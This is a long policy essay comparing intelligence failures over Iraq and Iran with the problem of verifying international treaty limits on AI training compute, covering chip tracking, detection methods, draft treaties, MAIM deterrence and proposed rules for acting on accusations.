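American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva on 26 February and planned technical talks for the following week. Iran had reportedly offered to pause enrichment for years, accept broad verification and stop accumulating enriched uranium. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said a deal was "within our reach". Trump said on 27 February that he was "not happy" with the negotiations and attacked Iran the next day. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for negotiated limits on weapons, concluded that he had not exhausted diplomacy, though it conceded that the enrichment programme Iran wanted after the pause was larger than the country needed. Another week of talks might have failed, but waiting would have done little harm.

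Analysts were right about some of what followed. Price and Jalonick's *U.S. intel assessment* (2026) reported that shortly before the war they had judged American intervention unlikely to change the regime. The opening attacks killed Khamenei, and Gabbard testified 18 days later that the regime appeared intact but largely degraded. In May, after two months of war, officials familiar with the assessments said Iran would still need up to a year to build a bomb, the same estimate as the previous summer, according to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026).

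Nobody has searched Iran the way the Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq, so a hidden weapons effort remains possible. Neither Trump nor Netanyahu had produced evidence of one when the second war began.

### Inspectors after the second war

An interim deal between Washington and Tehran in June 2026 was supposed to bring inspectors back. Grossi indicated that they would visit the enrichment sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026). Iran did not let them in. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any penalty, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In October Grossi asked the Council for immediate access, which he called Iran's legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog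 chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

By mid-November the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran said monitoring could not resume while Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities again. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and feared that inspectors' findings would be misused, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling".

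Both complaints may be justified. Iran has a legal duty to admit inspectors, and it has let them into undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor. A government secretly recovering its uranium would keep inspectors away from the tunnels, but so might one that fears giving away targets. Iran's refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a weapons effort than it would have been before June 2025.

### Why accurate analysis did not bind the president

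The analysts' caution restrained Bush in 2007 partly because of Iraq. His agencies had published a clear conclusion, he had already led the country into one war on bad intelligence, and he expected to have to justify another. Trump faced an equally clear public conclusion in 2025 and rejected it. The wording of the standards had hardly changed between the two decisions.

Reform did make the claims of 2026 easier to check. The public did not learn in detail how the White Paper had misstated the Iraq estimate until July 2004, 16 months after the invasion. Reporters could test Trump's missile claim two days after he made it, before the attack, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had already published its judgment. But a disclosure can stop a war only if someone with the power to block it acts on the disclosure. MPs had that power in 2013 because Cameron had asked them to vote on military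 action in Syria. Trump did not ask Congress to authorise either attack on Iran.

A president can also change who does the analysis. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency had produced an early assessment that the June strikes had set Iran back by only a few months, which Trump had angrily denied. Officials cited a loss of confidence and did not publicly connect the dismissal to that assessment.

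## What evidence of covert AI training would consist of

Before June 2025, inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium, but they could not tell from the weight what Iran meant to do with it. A limit on AI training would be harder to check because the prohibited act is a calculation. It runs on ordinary commercial chips, may take only days, and produces a file that fits on a few hard drives.

No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted some. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning any training run above 10^24 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and think superintelligent AI built with current methods could cause human extinction. Their cap is low by current standards, since training the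 Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

If states adopted this cap and one accused another of secretly exceeding it, the accuser would have to show that the accused state had enough chips, that those chips were used together for training, and that the total exceeded the cap. Most of the likely evidence concerns only whether the state had the chips.

| Evidence | Innocent explanations | How a violator could avoid leaving it |
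|---|---|---|
| Chips missing from sales records | Scrapped, resold or double-counted chips | Buy through front companies in other countries |
| High, steady power use | Cryptocurrency mining, cold storage, permitted AI work | Generate power on site, or split the load |
| Satellite or infrared images of a large, heavily cooled building | An ordinary data centre or factory | Use small, disguised or underground sites |
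| A supplier's delivery records | A permitted buyer | Rent chips abroad |
| A whistleblower | A mistake, a grudge, hope of a reward | Employ few people and tell them little |
| Intercepted messages | Talk about a permitted run | Keep sensitive orders off the network |
| A sudden jump in a model's ability | Better methods, or copying from another model | Keep the model secret |

### The missing chips

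*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), also written at MIRI, recommends tracking chips rather than hoping to spot secret data centres. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. A state would therefore find it very hard to produce modern AI chips in secret.

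Chips sold before an agreement begins are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, but about a million chips, roughly 5 per cent of the total, would still be missing.

In a hypothetical case, sales records show that a state bought a million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI computing, and inspectors cannot trace 2 per cent of them. Each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its theoretical peak.

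- Missing chips: 1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000
- Combined speed: 20,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second
- Time to reach the cap: 10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours

The result depends heavily on the cap. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list would set it at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

| Cap | 20,000 chips | 2,000 chips | 200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 35 hours | 14 days | 5 months |
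| 10^25 FLOP | 14 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years |

The figure of 20,000 missing chips is a difference between records, like the figure for Iraq's "unaccounted for" bombs. The gap may consist of broken chips that nobody recorded as scrapped, or of sales that two dealers both reported. An accuser could truthfully say that 20,000 chips were enough to break the agreement in a day and a half, but that assumes the chips exist, still work, and sit together in one powered and connected cluster.

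If honest states' chip records usually have gaps as large as the accused state's, the gap has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's mind. A complete set of records would not clear the accused state either, because any chips it had smuggled in from a third country would be missing from that country's records instead.

### What satellites and power meters can find

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that the chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are rare on American commercial buildings of that size, so a row of them would stand out. A site with 1,000 chips could use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 would fit inside a 12-metre shipping container.

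Tests of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images gave similar results. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones.

Electricity records have the same weakness for small facilities, and they can be ambiguous for large ones too. Data centres and cryptocurrency mines both run day and night, and the US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Infrared images can show that a building gives off heat, but not what its computers are calculating.

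These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state tried to hide a site, investigators could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though larger sites in that range would be difficult to hide. The 20,000 missing chips in the example fall within that range.

A state might even put its data centres under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that heat from a working site would probably be undetectable from above except in calm, shallow water. Satellites would be more likely to detect construction, which needs large shipyards and specialised cable-laying ships. The main obstacle to running such a site is maintenance. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 chips over 54 days, it had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and repairs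 often require someone to replug or clean a cable. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely. Maintenance would matter less for a 35-hour run, which would have about a dozen interruptions at Meta's rate.

### Why finding the data centre would not settle the matter

An accuser who found the 20,000 chips would still have to show what they had been used for. The same chips can answer users' questions with an existing model, train small models that the agreement permits, or train a prohibited one. Measurements could show that the aluminum tubes suited a rocket better than a centrifuge, but a data centre may suit permitted and prohibited work equally well, and its operator can switch between them overnight.

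Investigators would therefore need evidence of past use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to get it:

- security features inside the chips that record what they run
- devices that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
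- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

They treat satellite images only as a supplement. They expect that a state could get around the first three until researchers have made much more progress.

Investigators could combine these records in what researchers call compute accounting. The operator declares every job, inspectors rerun a sample to check the declarations, and both sides add up the chip-hours to see whether enough are unaccounted for to allow a violation. The accounts would have to be nearly complete, because a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours at the speed assumed above, only 0.4 per cent of the roughly 175 million that 20,000 chips provide in a year. An honest operator could easily lose that much to crashed jobs and idle machines, and then be unable to prove that no prohibited run had taken place.

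It might be easier to make data centres less ambiguous in the first place. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still serve users efficiently, but they would be poorly suited to a large training run, which requires chips to exchange data constantly.

### Witnesses and intercepted messages

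Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so states could start them early. Baker and colleagues warn that nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. In Iraq, analysts wrongly believed Curveball and wrongly dismissed informants who said the weapons were gone.

An engineer who reports a secret training run could supply details that others can check, such as serial numbers or when jobs ran. But someone who worked on one part of a large job may not know its total size, and so may sincerely report a violation that did not happen. Staff who deny a violation may be equally ill-informed.

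Intercepted messages would be hard to interpret, for the same reasons that Powell misread the order to remove the words "nerve agents". A manager who tells staff to stop writing "frontier training" in their emails may be hiding a prohibited run, or may fear that a careless phrase will start an investigation.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Governments already argue over evidence of this kind, although the rules at issue are American export controls, not limits on training. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model approached the performance of leading American systems although Moonshot had comparatively little computing power, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026).

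Within days Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, offered two explanations. He wrote that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US government bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used others in Thailand, "likely" for training. He also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training K3 on the outputs of an American model, in this case Anthropic's Fable. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected that there was no evidence of distillation, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

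Both accusations could be true, but they are competing explanations of K3's ability. The more Moonshot gained by copying or by better methods, the less its success shows about its chips.

#### Traces in the weights

In November the research group Unemployment Labs published better evidence about the chips. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examines models' published weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer starts by filling a model with random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Faint traces of this pattern remain after training. The group searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced the traces.

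Six recent models from four Chinese companies, including K3, matched Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. Their strongest matches ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. By chance, the best match in such a search should reach about 8 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. *SeedPrints* (2025) supports the underlying idea, since its tests could distinguish models that differed only in their starting seed, even after further training on other data.

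This is strong evidence that Moonshot had access to Blackwell chips, so that part of the July accusation now looks well founded. It does not test the distillation claim. Unemployment Labs says its findings do not show where the chips were, how Moonshot got access to them, or whether anyone broke export rules. The traces identify the chip that created the starting numbers, from which we infer that the same kind of chip did the training.

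The method would be much less useful against a state that was trying to hide its training. Investigators need the weights, which a secret project would not publish. A developer who knew about the test could also create the starting numbers on a permitted chip and then train on other chips.

#### Chips abroad

The location of a training run matters because Chinese companies have often rented advanced chips in other countries without importing them. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) describes them hurrying to reserve more in November because they feared Washington would restrict remote use. An AI agreement would have to specify whether a training run on rented chips counted against the country where the chips were, the country of the company using them, or both.

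There is also physical evidence that restricted chips reached China itself. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced one GB300 server rack at the data centre to the manufacturer Gigabyte. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) relies on purchasing records. *Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips* (Barmann, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a Singapore cloud company bought 22 Dell servers with restricted chips and was involved in smuggling chips to a Shanghai data centre.

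At the usual eight chips each, twenty-two servers hold 176 chips, which would take about five and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP at the speed assumed above. A shipment that size could therefore be enough to break MIRI's cap, though it would be too small to matter under a cap of 10^27 FLOP.

### Missed runs and false alarms

K3, a model close to the best in the world, also shows how easily investigators could miss a violation. Unemployment Labs estimates that Moonshot needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months to train it. Even if they were no faster than H100s, 2,000 chips would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations in two months, four times MIRI's cap. At somewhat under 2 kilowatts each, 3,000 chips would draw roughly 5 megawatts before cooling, too little for satellites to detect the site reliably.

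Investigators who act on weaker signs can miss fewer violations, but they will accuse more innocent states. Suppose, with invented figures, that they screen 10,000 buildings, 10 of which contain secret AI sites.

| Standard of suspicion | Secret sites found | Secret sites missed | Innocent buildings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: flags 90% of secret sites and 1% of the others | 9 | 1 | 100 |
| High: flags 50% of secret sites and 0.01% of the others | 5 | 5 | 1 |

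With the low standard, only 9 of the 109 flagged buildings, about 8 per cent, are secret sites. With the high standard, five in six are, but half the secret sites go undetected. The 2003 failure is a reason to prefer the high standard, while the crash nuclear programme that everyone missed in 1990 is a reason to prefer the low one. Investigators can reduce both false accusations and missed sites by combining independent kinds of evidence. Satellites and electricity records are not fully independent, since a small site can escape both.

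The danger of a missed training run depends on its size and methods. Models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP already exist, so a run slightly above that cap would break the agreement but not necessarily create a new danger. A run a thousand times larger might be far more dangerous, as might a small one that used much better algorithms. Proving a breach therefore does not prove an emergency, but a government that dismisses a small breach may be overlooking the first part of a larger project.

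### Where the comparison with Iraq fails

American leaders expected invading Iraq to do the United States little harm, but a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a war that destructive is not worth starting even with proof of a violation. Nuclear powers are therefore more likely to leave a violation unpunished than to invade each other on false evidence. Iraq is a closer comparison for a weaker country that hosts chips for someone else, as Kratsios said Thailand had done for Moonshot.

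Governments held most of the important intelligence on Iraq in 2002, whereas chipmakers, server manufacturers and cloud companies hold much of the evidence about AI chips. This could help, because outsiders can compare one company's records with another's. But a company has an interest in not reporting that its chips went to a banned customer, because it may lose sales or face prosecution. Nvidia's chief executive had such an interest when he disagreed with the White House.

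Once a training run has finished, the model's owners can copy its weights to other sites within hours. Bombing the data centre will not remove the model, whereas a missile factory stays where it is and destroying it sets a programme back. Force would therefore work best before or during training, when evidence is likely to be weakest. Copying can also mislead the accuser, since a state could suddenly have advanced AI that it stole or bought rather than trained.

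Iraq would have needed a large plant to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, but Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large AI training run. Inspectors who visited one of these sites might correctly report that it was too small to have done the training alone.

Blix asked for months to complete inspections, and Iraq would have needed years to build a bomb, but an AI training run could finish before a council had scheduled a meeting. Algorithms also improve, so developers need less computing power over time to reach the same ability, and a cap on computing power would have to fall to give the same protection. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the cap falls, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings.

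By 2003 UN inspectors had more than a decade of records on Iraq, trained staff and a legal right to enter any site. No international body has comparable powers over AI data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check limits on research, some of them aimed at covert projects, but states would still have to build the institutions to use them. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, while most of the more technical methods need years of development. If a state made an accusation before those institutions existed, other governments would have no international inspectors like Blix or ElBaradei to report what was inside the data centre.

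## Rules for acting on an accusation of covert AI training

Two published draft treaties would create international inspectors for AI data centres, but both would also let a state use force before the inspectors had reported. Another proposal needs no treaty and relies on rival states threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. All three need a way to handle accusations that are sincere but wrong.

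### The MIRI draft and the book treaty

The agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. Sixteen H100 chips could reach the lower threshold in about a week, and states would have to move any more powerful group of chips into declared, monitored buildings.

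The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other states might join later. The council could act only by consensus, so if the United States accused China, China could block a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice search of a suspected site. If the council did order an inspection, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator" of disputes, but it could hardly be neutral unless the dispute was between countries outside the council.

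Neither power would need the other's consent to use force. Any member state could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres, if it had "credible evidence" that someone was working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or was about to. The actions would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, so except in an emergency the state would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to say publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

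Under these rules, a state would need more permission to inspect a suspected site than to attack it.

The standard of credible evidence is also weak, because American agencies called Curveball "credible" too. Scher and colleagues do not say who judges credibility, so in practice the state that wants to attack would decide. They would also presume that any unauthorised run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. One advantage is that the accuser would not have to prove what the other government intended, which was the hardest question about Iran. But a state that slightly exceeded the cap would be presumed to be endangering everyone on earth.

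Scher and colleagues cite precedents for protective actions that include the air strikes on Iraq in December 1998 and on Iran in June 2025, but not the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They say precedents show only that a measure is feasible, not that it works. These two precedents are not encouraging, since both Iraq and Iran kept inspectors out afterwards.

A similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft has the same thresholds and nearly the same article on protective actions, but a different council. This council would consist of the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states, and a majority of the 15 could order a challenge inspection. No single power could block an inspection, but an accused state could delay one by rejecting individual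 inspectors.

Both texts give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge an accusation and five days to explain itself. An unsatisfied accuser can ask the council to investigate. The council would also review any attack afterwards. If it found that the attack was unnecessary or hit the wrong target, it could call for sanctions on the attacker or make it give up AI hardware. The United States or China could veto such a finding against itself under the MIRI draft, but not under the book treaty. Neither text mentions compensation for a country attacked by mistake.

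### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to answer any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage, and they argue that no state will make such a bid because each knows this. The sabotage would start with covert interference and could escalate through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. To keep the sabotage under control, states would discuss which projects they considered intolerable, build data centres away from cities and work towards mutual inspection.

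MAIM means attacking first, although its name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which states threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to America's "ongoing" pre-emption of Iran's nuclear work. They wrote that in September 2025, three months after the first American strikes. The United States attacked Iran again five months later, so the first strikes had not settled the matter.

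*Superintelligence Strategy* may describe what states would do anyway. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats threats of sabotage as a possible default if there is no agreement. A standoff based on such threats would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects clearly and disrupt them.

Critics doubt that states can observe rivals' AI programs well enough for deterrence to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. The article also describes how fear could escalate, since a state that expects sabotage has a reason to strike first.

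MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the proposal is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a state cannot tell when to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a nuclear launch is unmistakable while AI improves in small steps, so it is unclear which step should provoke a response. They also warn that sabotage could escalate, because a 2018 American policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

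*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the hypothetical case closest to Iraq. A government wrongly believes that a rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. The government considers firing missiles at the building, a strike that would risk nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still do not reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot tell which is riskier.

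Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of a mistaken attack comes from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM, which at least provides warnings and a gradual response. They have a point, since the governments that accused Iraq went to war without a theory of sabotage. They also defend vague red lines. No rival knows exactly which cyberattack would bring an American nuclear response, and none has tested the limit. Laws also contain vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people.

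The legal comparison is incomplete because MAIM has no court to judge what was reasonable, so the accuser decides what was intolerable. Resolution 1441 was vague about what would justify war, and each government interpreted it in its own favour.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage can deter a rival even if nobody can tell who carried it out. That may be true, but secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct, because a state that does not know who sabotaged its data centre, or why, cannot show the saboteur that the accusation was false.

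| | MIRI draft | Book treaty | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order an inspection | The United States and China, if both agree | A majority of the council | Nobody, unless rivals negotiate inspections |
| Who decides to use force | Any member state | Any member state | Any rival able to do so |
| On what evidence | "Credible evidence" of work on superintelligence | The same | The rival's belief that a project is an imminent threat |
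| After a mistaken attack | A review, which an attacker on the council could block | A review decided by majority vote | No set procedure |

### Data centres hit in the 2026 war

MAIM assumes that states can damage each other's data centres, and the war with Iran gave some evidence that they can. On 1 March 2026, the day after the American and Israeli attack, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirates region went offline. It also reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises the industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

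Amazon said the strikes had damaged the buildings and their power supply, and that water used to fight the fires had caused more damage (Fortune, 2026). The company expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Later in March, w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* described more trouble in Bahrain, although Amazon's status page did not list it as a new event.

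These were known commercial sites, so the strikes do not show that a state could find and destroy a hidden one. They also do not show that bombing would end an AI project. MIRI describes war games in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI work and slowed it without stopping it.

The strikes do show that retaliation can harm others besides the attacker. The outages disrupted ordinary services that Amazon's customers depended on, such as storage and databases. The damage was in the Emirates and Bahrain, although it was the United States and Israel that had attacked Iran. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) warns that data centres across the region are now at significant risk, which threatens the Gulf states' plans to build their economies around AI. A country that attacked a data centre on a false accusation might therefore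 provoke retaliation against sites its own companies run abroad.

### Eight rules and the test of March 2003

Each of the main failures over Iraq suggests a rule that could be part of an AI agreement.

| What went wrong over Iraq | Rule for an AI agreement |
|---|---|
| Blair, one of the accusers, decided that Iraq had failed to comply | A body the accuser does not control establishes the facts |
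| Agencies relied on reports whose origin they did not know | The accuser gives that body the raw evidence and explains where it came from |
| The White Paper and the dossier hid doubts, and nobody updated them | The accuser publishes its confidence and any dissent, and revises both after inspections |
| Resolution 1441 had no clear trigger | The agreement lists in advance the observable facts that permit each response |
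| The invasion began while inspectors wanted more months | Inspectors get a fixed period before anyone may use force |
| Nobody could undo the invasion | States try reversible measures first |
| The authorisations of 1990 and 2002 had no end date | Permission to use force lapses unless a new finding renews it |
| The fullest inquiry reported 13 years later | An independent review begins on a set date and can award compensation |

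#### Facts and evidence

There were independent inspectors in March 2003, and the invaders overruled them. The inspectors' reports obliged the Security Council only to meet. Suppose Britain's attorney general had required a finding from Blix instead of from Blair. Blix might well have found that Iraq was not cooperating fully, since he had just told the Council that Iraq's cooperation was not "immediate". Britain could then have gone to war with what looked like the inspectors' support. An independent body is a better safeguard if it has to answer a narrower question, such as whether Iraq was enriching uranium. ElBaradei had found no evidence that it was.

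The IAEA recognised the Niger documents as forgeries within 27 days of receiving them. If American officials had handed over their copies in October 2002, the agency could have reached the same conclusion in November, two months before Bush said in his State of the Union address that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. That would have removed one claim, but the case for war did not depend on it.

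An accuser could share some AI evidence more easily than an informant's name. Inspectors can check a chip's serial number against sales records, and several laboratories could repeat a test on a model's weights. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing, but in a dispute the council would have to supply only "appropriate information" of its own. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers, who may need it for protection. But the hope of asylum may have led Curveball to lie, so inspectors would have to check whistleblowers' claims before anyone acted on them.

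Published doubts would have mattered most in October 2002, when Congress voted. In March 2003, Britain lacked a new assessment that took account of the inspections. If the rules had required one after the briefings of 7 March, members of Parliament could have read it before they voted on the 18th. It might have changed some votes, but it would not have bound Bush, just as the agencies' published view of Iran did not bind Trump in 2025.

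#### Triggers and time limits

A trigger could have made a larger difference, depending on its wording. If Resolution 1441 had permitted force only after inspectors found a stock of chemical or biological weapons or a working nuclear programme, the invaders could not have claimed its authority. If the trigger had been "any prohibited weapon", they could have pointed to the Al Samoud 2 missiles, even though Iraq was destroying them. A trigger should therefore specify how large a violation has to be and whether it must be ongoing.

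For AI, the number of undeclared chips could determine the response, because it limits how fast a state could train a model. MIRI also prefers acting on early warning signs of this kind, such as the concentration of chips in one place, to waiting until AI systems are doing AI research by themselves. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 50 undeclared H100s would need about a year and a half to reach 10^24 FLOP. Finding that many chips would justify an inspection but not an air strike.

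A guaranteed inspection period would probably have made more difference than better evidence would have, if the United States had respected it. UNMOVIC had planned a 120-day programme, which would have run until mid-July if counted from 19 March, when the Security Council met to discuss it. The IAEA would probably have settled the nuclear question by then, though UNMOVIC might still have been looking for anthrax.

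The rules must also specify what happens after an inconclusive result. Under the resolution Britain proposed in March 2003, Iraq would have been in breach unless the Council cleared it. An AI agreement could set the opposite default, under which monitoring continues but nobody gains permission to attack. This is fairer to a state that cannot prove its innocence, but it also lets a state that cheats skilfully go unpunished.

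Inspectors of AI sites would have days, not months. Under the dispute procedure in both drafts, an accused state could take five days to explain itself and another day to open its doors. Even if the council decided instantly, a run that began on the day of the accusation could reach the cap in that time with

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 518,400 seconds) ≈ 4,800 chips

The accuser could save time by asking for a challenge inspection straight away. If the council agreed at once and inspectors arrived within 24 hours, only a site with about 29,000 chips or more could finish a training run before they arrived. A run already under way would need less time, so the accused state should have to switch off the disputed chips as soon as it received the accusation.

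#### Limits on force

Such a shutdown is reversible and fairly cheap. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, idling 20,000 chips for six days would cost about $5.8 million, which the accuser could repay if it was wrong. The drafts contain similar powers. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body pause a declared training run that showed worrying signs, and the book treaty would require operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Inspectors would have to enter a hidden site before they could confirm that its chips were off.

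A rule requiring reversible measures first would have restrained the invaders of Iraq less, because they could say that twelve years of sanctions, inspections and limited air strikes had failed. Their opponents could have answered that these measures had kept Iraq disarmed, but nobody could prove that until after the invasion.

An expiry date would have had a clearer effect, at least in Britain. Goldsmith's legal case for war rested entirely on reviving the Security Council's 1990 authorisation of force. If that had expired, Britain would have needed a new resolution, and it did not have the votes for one. Goldsmith could not have given the armed forces the plain assurance they wanted, and Britain might well have stayed out of the war.

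In Washington, the effect of an expiry date would have depended on when it fell. If the October 2002 authorisation had expired at the end of January 2003, Congress would have voted again just after Blix's most critical briefing and would probably have renewed it. A vote in mid-March would have come after ElBaradei reported finding no nuclear programme.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an emergency change to the training threshold lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The draft sets no time limit on the use of force in a protective action, which ends when the coalition certifies that the threat is over, when the target gives up its chips, or when the attacker itself decides that the danger has passed.

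Knowing that a review would follow would not have deterred Bush or Blair, because both expected the search for weapons to prove them right. A review can still affect the next decision, just as the failure in Iraq influenced the British Parliament's refusal to support strikes on Syria in 2013. It would have that effect sooner if it started within weeks of the attack and the attacking country had no vote on the result.

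### Whether waiting is too dangerous

Many people who fear superintelligence would object that an AI agreement cannot afford these delays. The answer depends on how likely the accusation is to be true and on what a mistake in either direction would cost. Let

- **q** be the probability that the accusation is true
- **W** be the harm that an attack would do
- **H** be the harm if a real project went ahead
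- **d** be the chance that a real project becomes unstoppable during the inspection.

Attacking at once costs W. Suppose that inspectors always find the truth, and that the accuser then attacks only a guilty state that it can still stop. On average, waiting costs

q × (d × H + (1 − d) × W)

If H is larger than W, waiting is better when

d < (1 − q) × W ÷ (q × (H − W))

The table gives the largest risk of being too late that would still make it worth waiting.

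| Harm of missing a real project | Accusation 10% likely | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the harm of an attack | Any | Any | 11% |
| 10 times | Any | 11% | 1.2% |
| 100 times | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

The bottom row shows why Scher and colleagues, who think superintelligence could kill everyone, allow states to act before the council has ruled. If the stakes are that unequal, even a small risk of being too late can outweigh a large risk of attacking an innocent country. But attacking a nuclear power might also cause a catastrophe, which would move the decision towards the top row. Governments can also get the numbers badly wrong, as an American official in 2003 would have done by putting the chance of a secret Iraqi programme at 90 per cent and using that column.

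A shutdown during the inspection improves the choice by lowering d without an attack. A refusal by the accused state is observable, so it could be used to trigger stronger measures. It would not prove guilt, since the state may have military secrets to protect. To address that concern, the agreement could let the state move the inspection to equipment that reveals less.

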